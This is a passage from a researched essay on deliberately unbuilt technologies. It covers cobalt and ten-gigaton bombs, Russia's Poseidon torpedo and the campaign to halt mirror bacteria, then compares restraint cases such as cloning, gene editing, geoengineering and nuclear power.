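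The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that if that conference only starts another process, the countries may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put anything into effect.

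## The cobalt bomb and the ten-gigaton bomb: designs no one is known to have built

Soviet leaders made weapons out of smallpox and plague, although an epidemic could have reached their own cities. In the 1950s physicists described two nuclear weapons that would have been at least as dangerous to their owners, and as far as anyone knows, no country built either. A cobalt bomb would have left radioactive dust on the ground for decades. Sundial, which the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1954, would have exploded with the force of ten gigatons (ten billion tons) of TNT.

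### Szilard's warning

At the end of January 1950, President Harry Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Four weeks later, Bethe, Brown and colleagues discussed on American radio what the weapon might do (*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, warned that many hydrogen bomb explosions would fill the air with radioactive carbon. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939, replied that someone could deliberately do far worse.

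Most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, and a hydrogen bomb releases enormous numbers of neutrons. Szilard imagined using them to make an element that would stay radioactive for years and settle over the whole earth as dust. He calculated that exploding about five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen this way would kill everybody.

He meant this as a warning, because he thought Americans needed to know what their president had decided to build. He never mentioned cobalt in the discussion, only an element that would "live for five years". That description fits radioactive cobalt well, and the idea became known as the cobalt bomb.

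### Why the fallout would last

Ordinary cobalt is a stable metal whose nuclei each contain 27 protons and 32 neutrons. A nucleus that absorbs one more neutron becomes cobalt-60, which is unstable and eventually turns into nickel, giving off gamma rays that pass easily through the human body.

Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, so half of any amount decays in that time. The fraction left after *t* years is one half to the power *t*/5.27, or about 27% after ten years and about a thousandth after 53.

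This half-life is unusually bad for survivors because cobalt-60 decays fast enough to be dangerous but too slowly for anyone to wait it out. Atoms that decay within days give off intense radiation, but people can stay in a shelter until it fades. Atoms that last for thousands of years release their radiation so slowly that the same number of them does much less harm in a lifetime.

An hour after an explosion, the fallout from an ordinary hydrogen bomb would be about 15,000 times as radioactive as the cobalt-60 from a cobalt bomb of similar size. The two would be about equal after six months, and after five years the cobalt would be 150 times as radioactive.

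Szilard's calculation assumed that the dust would spread over the whole earth. Real fallout comes down in patches, so some places would probably escape the worst of it and some people would survive. But which places escaped would depend on the wind, and Szilard said nobody yet knew whether an attacker could rely on it to carry the dust to one country. The programme's chairman, Harrison Brown, drew the "ironical conclusion" that it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than just some of them, and Szilard agreed.

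### Cobalt in two real explosions

In September 1957 Britain exploded a small atomic bomb containing cobalt pellets at Maralinga in South Australia. Scientists hoped to use the pellets as a tracer to estimate the power of the explosion, but they considered the experiment a failure and did not repeat it. The Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs' *Operations Buffalo and Antler* reports that people later found some of the pellets by accident, and that special aircraft flew them to Britain in large lead containers.

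The Maralinga bomb contained cobalt but was not a cobalt bomb in Szilard's sense, because nobody designed it to contaminate land. At most, it was an unintended test of one component.

The Soviet Union also produced cobalt-60 unintentionally in 1971, when it set off three nuclear charges to help dig a canal. Most of it came from the steel around the charges. By 2011 more than 99% of this cobalt-60 had decayed, but the rest still accounted for about half of the gamma radiation at the site. A forest now grows around the lake the explosion made, so lasting contamination does not always leave a place lifeless.

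### What is known about Poseidon

The best reason to think a cobalt bomb may have been built is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. A page leaked in 2015, apparently from its design documents, described a weapon that would leave wide areas too radioactive to use for a long time. *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, a Russian government newspaper, speculated that the warhead would be a cobalt bomb.

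Nobody has confirmed this, and the leak may have been deliberate. The description would also fit an ordinary warhead. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) that a very large bomb exploded at sea level could contaminate hundreds of thousands of square miles without any cobalt.

The evidence for the torpedo is better than the evidence for its supposed warhead. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that Russia has been testing Poseidon for at least a decade. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that the torpedo's reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time". The Khabarovsk, the first of a new class of submarines designed to carry the weapon, went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, reported in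 October that experts expected the first Poseidons to go on patrol by the end of the decade.

Poseidon's effectiveness as a weapon is less clear. Russian experts say it can travel at 60 to 70 knots, faster than any submarine, but *Signal and Substance*, an analysis by the consultancy Grey Dynamics, disputes the claim that it is fast and can evade defences. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) counts it among several theatrical displays that exposed a gap between Russia's propaganda and its capabilities. If Poseidon does carry cobalt, the cobalt bomb has already been built, but so far the only public evidence that it does is a newspaper's guess about a leaked page.

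### Teller's ten gigatons

Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, had thought about enormous weapons since the Second World War. *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) retells a colleague's story that Teller kept a list of imaginary bombs on his blackboard, with a delivery method for each. For the largest he had written "Backyard", because it would probably have killed everyone on earth wherever it was detonated.

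In March 1954 the United States tested a fifteen-megaton bomb, equivalent to fifteen million tons of TNT, which produced much more fallout than its designers had expected. That July Edward Teller told a secret meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two far bigger weapons. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and Sundial 10,000.

After Teller left, the advisers recorded that they were "shocked". One suggested that such a bomb "would contaminate the Earth". In 1945, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had already estimated that ten to a hundred hydrogen bombs could put the human race in danger, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. The physicist I. I. Rabi, who had learned to distrust Teller's enthusiasms, guessed that the proposal was only an "advertising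 stunt".

Rabi was wrong, at least about Gnomon. Livermore had written at least forty reports on it by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956. The test never took place, and Wellerstein does not say why. When he obtained a few of the reports in 2015, the government had blacked out nearly every word. He found no sign that Sundial itself got beyond the design stage.

### Too big for the Air Force

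American generals wanted large bombs, but not ten-gigaton ones. In 1957 Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked President Dwight Eisenhower whether such a weapon was moral. Eisenhower ordered a study, which concluded that the bomb was probably "not appropriate", mainly because of the bad publicity it would bring. The study found no moral difference between large nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

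In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff asked about bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons, the largest a tenth as powerful as Sundial would have been. His staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be "feasible but not desirable", because lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders and even testing one might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force Council put off taking a position.

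### Two hundred Tsar Bombas

The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961 with a yield of 50 megatons. Sundial would have had 200 times the yield and flattened about 34 times as much ground, because the area of blast damage grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. This is only a rough guide, since an explosion of this size would blow a hole in the atmosphere. A study from 1963 estimated that a ten-gigaton bomb exploding 28 miles up could start fires across an area the size of France.

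The Tsar Bomba also shows how an abandoned weapon can be revived. In 1956 Soviet scientists built a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons, but officials postponed the test because nobody could predict the effects well enough. The government dismantled the bomb in 1958 and kept only the huge casing. When Nikita Khrushchev wanted a show of strength three years later, the designers came across the casing, and its size apparently inspired them to try for a full-scale test. They had a new bomb ready in about four months.

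Some of them later said that foreign press articles about gigaton bombs had also given them ideas. Bethe had worried about this in 1950, when he told the radio audience that he had opposed public discussion of the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision because it would show the Russians that Americans thought the weapon feasible.

Andrei Sakharov, who managed the project, halved the yield of the Tsar Bomba from the planned 100 megatons to reduce the fallout. In 1958 he had estimated that the radioactive carbon Bethe had mentioned would cause about 6,600 early deaths over 8,000 years for each megaton exploded, even in a "clean" bomb. At that rate, a single test of Sundial would eventually kill about 66 million people, including many in the country that tested it.

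### Why nobody built them

Existing weapons could do most of what either design would have done, and do it better. By the cube-root rule, ten thousand one-megaton bombs would devastate more than twenty times as much ground as one Sundial, and they could hit ten thousand targets. In 1960 the American stockpile had a total yield of about 20,000 megatons, equal to two Sundials. The United States could therefore destroy on a gigaton scale without building a gigaton bomb, which is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture.

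A cobalt bomb would have been redundant for a different reason. In the first weeks, when fallout could affect the course of a war, ordinary fallout is far more radioactive than cobalt fallout. The cobalt would have its greatest effect years later, when the winner might want to occupy the land and some of the cobalt might have drifted back to the country that used the bomb.

Wellerstein thinks the superpowers gave up giant bombs because such bombs were harder to use than smaller ones and came to symbolise how ridiculous the arms race was. He doubts that horror at the destruction was the reason. The evidence mostly supports him, but giant bombs were hard to use partly because they endangered their owner. The Air Force's first objection to a gigaton bomb was that the radioactivity might not stay in the enemy's country.

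From 1963 the Limited Test Ban Treaty was also an obstacle, because it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and very large explosions could not be contained underground. American officials understood that they could not have both the treaty and bombs of 50 to 100 megatons. In March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, formally asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry, but later that year he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons.

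That was not entirely candid. The Pentagon still secretly considered very large bombs "significantly superior" for destroying deep bunkers, and the government prepared to test one within ninety days if the treaty collapsed. But the Soviet Union kept to the treaty, and by the late 1960s interest had faded. The United States had given up something of modest value in return for a treaty, and it gave up much less by doing without Sundial.

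### A use for doomsday

Some people saw a use for a weapon that would kill everyone. In the 1950 broadcast, Szilard imagined the United States about to win a long war against the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could then threaten to set off its bombs and kill everybody unless the Americans stopped. Szilard did not think the Americans would dare to go on, and he said a country with such a weapon would be "invincible". Brown asked whether any nation would carry out the threat. Szilard did not know, but he asked who would take the risk of ignoring it.

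In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American strategist Herman Kahn took the idea further by imagining a "doomsday machine" that would go off automatically if an enemy attacked, so that nobody could doubt the threat. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single mistake could kill everyone.

Szilard's argument shows that a doomsday weapon had a possible use, but by the 1960s both superpowers could make much the same threat with ordinary warheads. They could also aim those warheads, use only some of them, or decide at the last moment not to use any. A cobalt bomb would have made the threat more frightening but no more credible, since carrying it out would still have been suicide.

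This could change if a country came to doubt that its ordinary weapons would get through. Kristensen (2026) reports that Russia's leaders have long seen American missile defences as a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. Poseidon would avoid those defences by travelling underwater. Russia gave a similar reason for its nuclear-powered cruise missile.

### Does it count as restraint?

As with Project Pluto, governments lost so little by doing without these weapons that it counts as restraint only in a weak sense. But the weapons were nearly useless partly because they were so dangerous. These cases suggest that a government can give up a technology without any agreement if it believes the technology would hurt its own people. A government that doubted the danger, or thought it could control the weapon, would have less reason to hold back.

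The cobalt bomb does poorly on the four tests for a deliberately unbuilt technology. A version that contaminated one region was probably feasible from the 1950s, and no cobalt bomb is confirmed to have been built. But no government is known to have paid for one or decided against building one. The closest thing to evidence of demand is that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered and then abandoned radiological weapons, or "death dust". Maas lists these weapons among his cases of restraint in Verfassungsblog.

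Sundial is a somewhat better example. Teller clearly wanted it, and his laboratory spent years on its smaller companion, Gnomon. Nobody is known to have built either. Their feasibility is harder to judge while the designs remain secret, but the Air Force thought a bomb of Gnomon's size might be possible, and the Tsar Bomba worked on the first attempt.

On the fourth test, the Air Force considered the danger of uncontrolled fallout when it declined to request a gigaton bomb. But even if the bomb had been safe for its owner, the generals would have had few targets for it. In 1962 a scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, remarked that the military would "feel good" with a few very large bombs in the stockpile, even though "no known targets" justified them. Sundial was probably left unbuilt on purpose, but the people who made that choice had little reason to want it.

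## Mirror life: a stop agreed before anyone can build it

Scientists are trying to stop mirror life before anyone can build it, whereas governments gave up the ten-gigaton bomb when their engineers could probably have built one. Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known living things. Biologists worry most about mirror bacteria, because bacteria multiply on their own, and people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems might have few defences against them.

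### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image versions, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. The two versions contain the same atoms but can act very differently when they meet another handed molecule, much as a left-handed glove does not fit a right hand. One version of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are handed too.

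Living things overwhelmingly make proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. Chemists can already make some proteins and stretches of DNA in mirror-image form. These mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) treats them as "not a focus of concern".

A mirror bacterium would have all its handed molecules reversed. On its own it should work just like an ordinary bacterium, since its parts would still fit one another. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and these molecules would all have to reverse at once, so someone would have to make the first one on purpose.

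### Why one might spread

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, Science, 2024) gave the main reasons for worry. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by whether molecules fit together. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells need, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. If whole mirror bacteria resisted immune defences as mirror proteins do, they might survive and keep multiplying. They might also infect an unusually wide range of species, because they would not need to be adapted to a particular host.

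Outdoors, too, viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have trouble feeding, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, but it could use some common nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues compare it to an invasive species with few natural predators.

Safeguards might fail. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could leave it out. Doctors might develop new drugs for people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* on a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help warn people but would not cure infections.

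All of this is inference from how molecules behave, since no mirror bacterium exists to test. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out the worst outcome, but they do not say it is likely.

### The warning of December 2024

The paper had 38 authors from nine countries, including China, the United States and India. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and sixteen members of national academies. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

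Some of them had also wanted to make mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up the year before the paper came out, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams that hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. Chinese and European public funders had supported similar projects. Scientists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life, but nobody studied the danger thoroughly for three decades.

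Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Others give a range of ten to thirty years. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, had not shortened that range by November 2026, so it looks like a rough guess. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might develop the ability sooner, perhaps with help from AI. The United States spent about $1 billion on the Boeing 2707 half a century ago, so a rich country or company could afford such an effort.

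The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that research with that goal not be permitted, and that funders say they will not pay for it. The group wanted to prevent a few late steps towards a mirror organism, such as making a complete set of a mirror bacterium's genes. It asked for no new restrictions on the study of individual mirror molecules as drugs or research tools. Mark Davis, an immunologist and co-author, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about mirror life now, "we can prevent that future completely".

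Adamala and colleagues said mirror life should not be built unless someone could show that the danger was much smaller than they feared. This was firmer than the "not yet" in many statements on heritable gene editing before He Jiankui's experiment, but they did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### Meetings, statements and money

Scientists discussed the warning throughout 2025. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently and supported its main findings. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists later met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester and discussed which research to put off limits.

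UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went furthest, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 but took no position. In the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo points out that nobody could enforce UNESCO's moratorium.

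Funders' decisions give the norm more force. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have said they will not support research aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A researcher turned down by one funder can try another, so Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to promise not to fund the creation of mirror life.

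In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium. He thought it was simple to ask scientists not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. Policy researchers have also suggested banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. No government seems to have adopted a binding rule specifically against mirror life by late 2026. Glickstein and colleagues were still laying the groundwork for policy discussions that November. Another international meeting was due in Singapore in the autumn.

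The people behind the warning have organised much of this discussion. Eleven of the paper's authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that has convened meetings and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, links the campaign to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. The agreement is therefore less independent than one might assume from the number of meetings. The German review and some signatories' decisions to give up their own projects are better evidence.

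### The case against stopping early

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules and is the best-known critic of the campaign. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical benefits. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) urged scientists to bridge their differences.

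The medical benefits are plausible. The body breaks down ordinary protein drugs quickly and sometimes mounts an immune response to them. Mirror versions could last longer and provoke a weaker immune response. If fear of an organism that may never exist delays such drugs, patients will suffer. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that the risks deserve thought but "we should not restrict research too early".

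Critics can also question how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Some amino acids and sugars of the less usual handedness occur in nature, so immune systems have had some exposure to them. The sugars on cell surfaces, which help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, vary in handedness between species. A mirror bacterium might also starve, or be outcompeted by ordinary microbes that have spent billions of years adapting. Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed widely about how immune systems would respond, and one said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking.

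Badly written bans also do harm. Charo told the workshop that early bans on human cloning often covered laboratory work unrelated to making a child. In the 1970s, some bans on fetal tissue research also covered embryo research because they defined a fetus as starting at fertilisation.

These are good arguments against restricting mirror molecules, but much weaker ones for making a mirror bacterium. WHO says chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without one, and sees few other benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. If the organism is far beyond present science, a ban on making it would give up almost nothing today. Scientists can also test some of the doubts about immunity by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such experiments. Its first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics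 would work on mirror bacteria, but whether the bacteria would escape the immune system is less certain.

### Where to draw the line

The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests, since the 2024 paper also recommended leaving mirror drugs unrestricted. The hardest dispute is over research that would help with both drugs and mirror life, and much of it concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror version could make mirror drugs more easily, but it would also bring mirror life closer. Some scientists think nobody should make one, while others would allow it outside living cells. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell.

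In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025), Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues tried to work out what makes a good stopping point. Two of the five had signed the Science paper, but the group thought it gave too little guidance on which earlier research to allow. A loose reading might permit everything up to the last easy step, while a strict one might forbid anything that could ever contribute to a mirror bacterium. That could rule out all of biochemistry, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

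They argue that the line should be clear enough for everyone to tell when a scientist has crossed it, and that it should mark a difference people care about. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" diseases would fail the first requirement, because people disagree about what is serious. The group compared five possible lines for mirror life. The earliest would stop useful research on ordinary cells, while the latest would allow a nearly complete organism that a careless or malicious person could then finish. They suggested that making a mirror ribosome could be forbidden for now, and the rule reconsidered as knowledge improves.

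Their model is the line between somatic and heritable gene editing, which they say has held for fifty years. He Jiankui crossed that line, and its clarity made his violation easy to condemn, but only after the twins were born. A mirror bacterium might spread around the world, so catching even one violation too late could be a disaster.

This is a reason to set the limit well short of the finished organism. An early limit also stops people from acquiring a stake in going further. Devaraj and colleagues warn that late-stage research could be hard to halt once scientists or companies had invested in it. Scientists' own doubts might also fade once they could see how to build the organism, as Oppenheimer's did over the hydrogen bomb. However, an early limit may delay some useful drugs or make them more expensive.

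### A promise that nobody has had to keep

Mirror life is not yet feasible, so its absence is neither evidence of restraint nor a counterexample to the claim that everything feasible gets built at least once. It is, however, the closest current test of whether people can stop a technology before the first prototype, and it has several advantages over the earlier cases.

Few laboratories could seriously attempt to build mirror life. A participant at the Geneva panel supposed that only twelve countries might have the resources. Under the assumptions that gave twenty laboratories an 82% chance of all abstaining, twelve countries would have about an 89% chance. The UN advisory board warns that the number able to do the work will grow as it becomes cheaper and simpler, so a stop that looks safe now may need stronger enforcement in twenty years.

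There is also little profit in the final step, making a mirror bacterium. A company can sell mirror molecules without it, whereas the most capable AI model is itself a valuable product. A military might still want a mirror bacterium, although it would endanger its owner as much as anyone else. That danger should deter most governments, but the Soviet Union prepared weapons with smallpox and plague despite a similar risk.

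Perhaps the greatest advantage of this halt is that researchers agreed to it so early. In July, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group still trying to make mirror life. Some of the people best able to make it have publicly promised not to, and they would probably notice if a colleague tried. But they might keep quiet, as scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans did, and no rule yet requires biologists to report a colleague working on mirror life.

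Scientists have given up little so far. The goal they dropped was at least ten years away, and they could keep their laboratories and still work on ordinary synthetic cells or mirror drugs. The promise will be harder to keep if somebody builds a mirror ribosome, or if a single laboratory can afford to make a mirror bacterium.

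## What let capable actors abstain

Scientists gave up little by promising not to make mirror bacteria, and most people who held back in the earlier cases also gave up little. The table compares the cases on this and other points. Its first row applies the four tests for a deliberately unbuilt technology: feasible, wanted, not known to exist, and absent mainly by choice.

| | Boeing 2707 | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Heritable gene editing | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Cobalt and ten-gigaton bombs | Mirror bacteria |
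|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests | Doubtful: cost explains its absence equally well | Fails: Russia has apparently flown one | Fails: three children born | Probably passes | Fails: several states built them | Cobalt: no clear demand. Ten-gigaton: probably passes, but few wanted it | Too early: not yet feasible |
| Capable actors | A few states and manufacturers | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Hundreds or thousands of scientists | A few skilled teams | Many states | Two or three nuclear powers | None yet; perhaps twelve countries could try |
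| Gain to first builder | Export sales, in a market that proved small | Small, partly prestige | Fame; a tiny medical market | Fame; a few private clients | Modest for a nuclear power | Almost none | Almost none |
| Substitutes | Ordinary jets | Ballistic missiles | Embryo testing | Donated eggs or sperm | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them | Ordinary hydrogen bombs | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
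| Cost and visibility | About $1 billion without a flight; public | $260 million without a flight; long test flights are hard to hide | Cheap; secret for at least seven months | Perhaps a few million dollars; many women would know | Large for an arsenal; secret for about seventeen years | Cost unknown; a full test would be obvious | Perhaps $500 million to $1 billion; colleagues might notice |
| Profitable intermediate steps | Few | None | Treatments for patients, embryo screening | Cloned pets, stem cells | Vaccines and drugs | None | Mirror drugs |
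| Stigma | Mild | Some | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Some | Strong among biologists |
| Penalties | None for building; overland speed ban from 1973 | None | Few criminal ones in 2018; heavier in China since | Bans in dozens of countries, but no US federal statute | Weak: Russia can veto Security Council action | None for building; test ban from 1963 | Loss of some funding |
| Verification | Unnecessary | None | None | None | None in the treaty | None for designs; tests are detectable | None |
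| How long restraint lasted | Since 1971, though rivals were already flying | About 37 years, until Russian work began | About six years | About eight years so far | United States: since 1969. Soviet Union: not at all | About seventy years so far, unless Russia's torpedo carries cobalt | No real test yet |

Several entries are judgements, especially those on stigma and on the gain to the first builder. Still, in every case most of the people who might have built the technology had something else that did much the same job. Substitutes can't be the whole explanation, because He Jiankui's patients and the Russian government had them too and still went ahead.

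The rows for penalties and verification are nearly empty. Nobody inspected anything in the cases where restraint lasted longest. Inspection may be unnecessary for things that hardly anyone wants, but that is little evidence of whether it is needed for technologies that many people want. Wider surveys of restraint include some technologies that many people want.

### Maas's list of 160

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who published a list of technologies left unbuilt, also has a much longer one. In online comments, Maas said it had about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed much more analysis.

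Deliberate restraint is only one of the causes he finds. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he suggests that some inventions came late because everyone overlooked the idea. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons, and a Soviet committee rejected OGAS, a plan for an early version of the internet. Other projects ended because of treaties, risk or cost.

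The sawmills are a useful example for someone who wants to stop a technology, because they suggest that doubt about the law can deter investors even without a ban. The inventions that went unnoticed are less useful, because nobody can arrange for that to happen.

The main objection to the list is that many of the technologies were too expensive or didn't work well enough. Maas says that electric cars lost the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this implausible and blamed the batteries, which have improved greatly since, with energy density rising about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. One can reply that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since buyers who cared more about clean air might have paid for better batteries sooner. But if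 nobody can separate the causes, the electric car is not evidence of restraint.

At least one technology on Maas's list was built. The list includes Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit and bounce radio signals off them. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and used them to send messages before giving up the idea.

Maas acknowledges these limits in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, the EA Forum version of his essay, which he calls an initial primer on research in progress. He still concludes that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict. Establishing that would require counting how often self-interest favoured building a technology and how often people then built it, and nobody has done so.

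### Giving up billions

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to estimate how much people gave up. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. This excludes the ten-gigaton bomb, whose fallout would have endangered its owner. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases.

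The most valuable of these technologies is geoengineering by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. No country has tried it. Heninger thinks this is mainly because climate scientists kept the subject out of research. Until 2006 they had a taboo on publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained off limits. Environmental groups campaigned against two proposed experiments after 2010, and neither went ahead. Nobody has tested the method outdoors, and governments are unwilling to use it untested.

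The estimated benefit depends on the method working about as well as its supporters hope, which the missing experiments would have tested. The norm that had stopped better-funded scientists also failed to stop a small startup called Make Sunsets. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that in April 2022 the company launched balloons full of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping they would burst and begin to cool the planet. A few balloons could not have had a measurable effect. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) finds that people increasingly present such methods as an emergency remedy.

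Nuclear power is a case of limited use, since many countries have reactors. In a companion study for AI Impacts, Heninger supposes that the United States moved a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear. If lighter regulation made nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid up to 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The $20 is a guess, based partly on much lower building costs in South Korea. The estimates for Germany are firmer because they concern reactors that actually closed. Closing half of the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and caused about 1,100 more deaths a year, while the reduction in waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion.

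Local protests in both countries grew into national movements. In the United States, stricter safety rules helped make reactors begun in the late 1970s nine times as expensive as those begun in the 1960s. But France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, so a norm that holds in one country may have little force in a neighbouring one. American attitudes may be changing. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms, which want electricity for their data centres, among the main backers of a nuclear revival.

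In a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine or study a disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing such trials for Covid-19 vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. The group's own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, more cautiously says that the trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved "many thousands of lives". It attributes much of the reluctance to run them to the incentives of ethics boards, which get the blame if a volunteer dies but not if a vaccine comes late.

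Challenge trials for Covid-19 were also delayed rather than left unbuilt. Researchers had run at least sixty such trials for other diseases since 1970. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to set them up for Covid-19. Researchers infected the first volunteers about a year into the pandemic. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes doctors who doubt that the trials were needed. One of them, Kirsten Lyke, pointed out that American researchers had managed ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine. If those trials were nearly as quick as challenge trials would have been, the estimated loss is too high.

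Even if all these estimates are right, they overstate how tempted anyone was. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. Pfizer might not have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The cases are good evidence that societies pass up large public benefits, but much weaker evidence that a company or government will pass up a large gain of its own.

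### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether capable actors will abstain, because a country that gets them keeps most of the benefit. The United States built one in 1945, so they can't test the claim that everything feasible gets built at least once, but many other governments then had to decide whether to follow.

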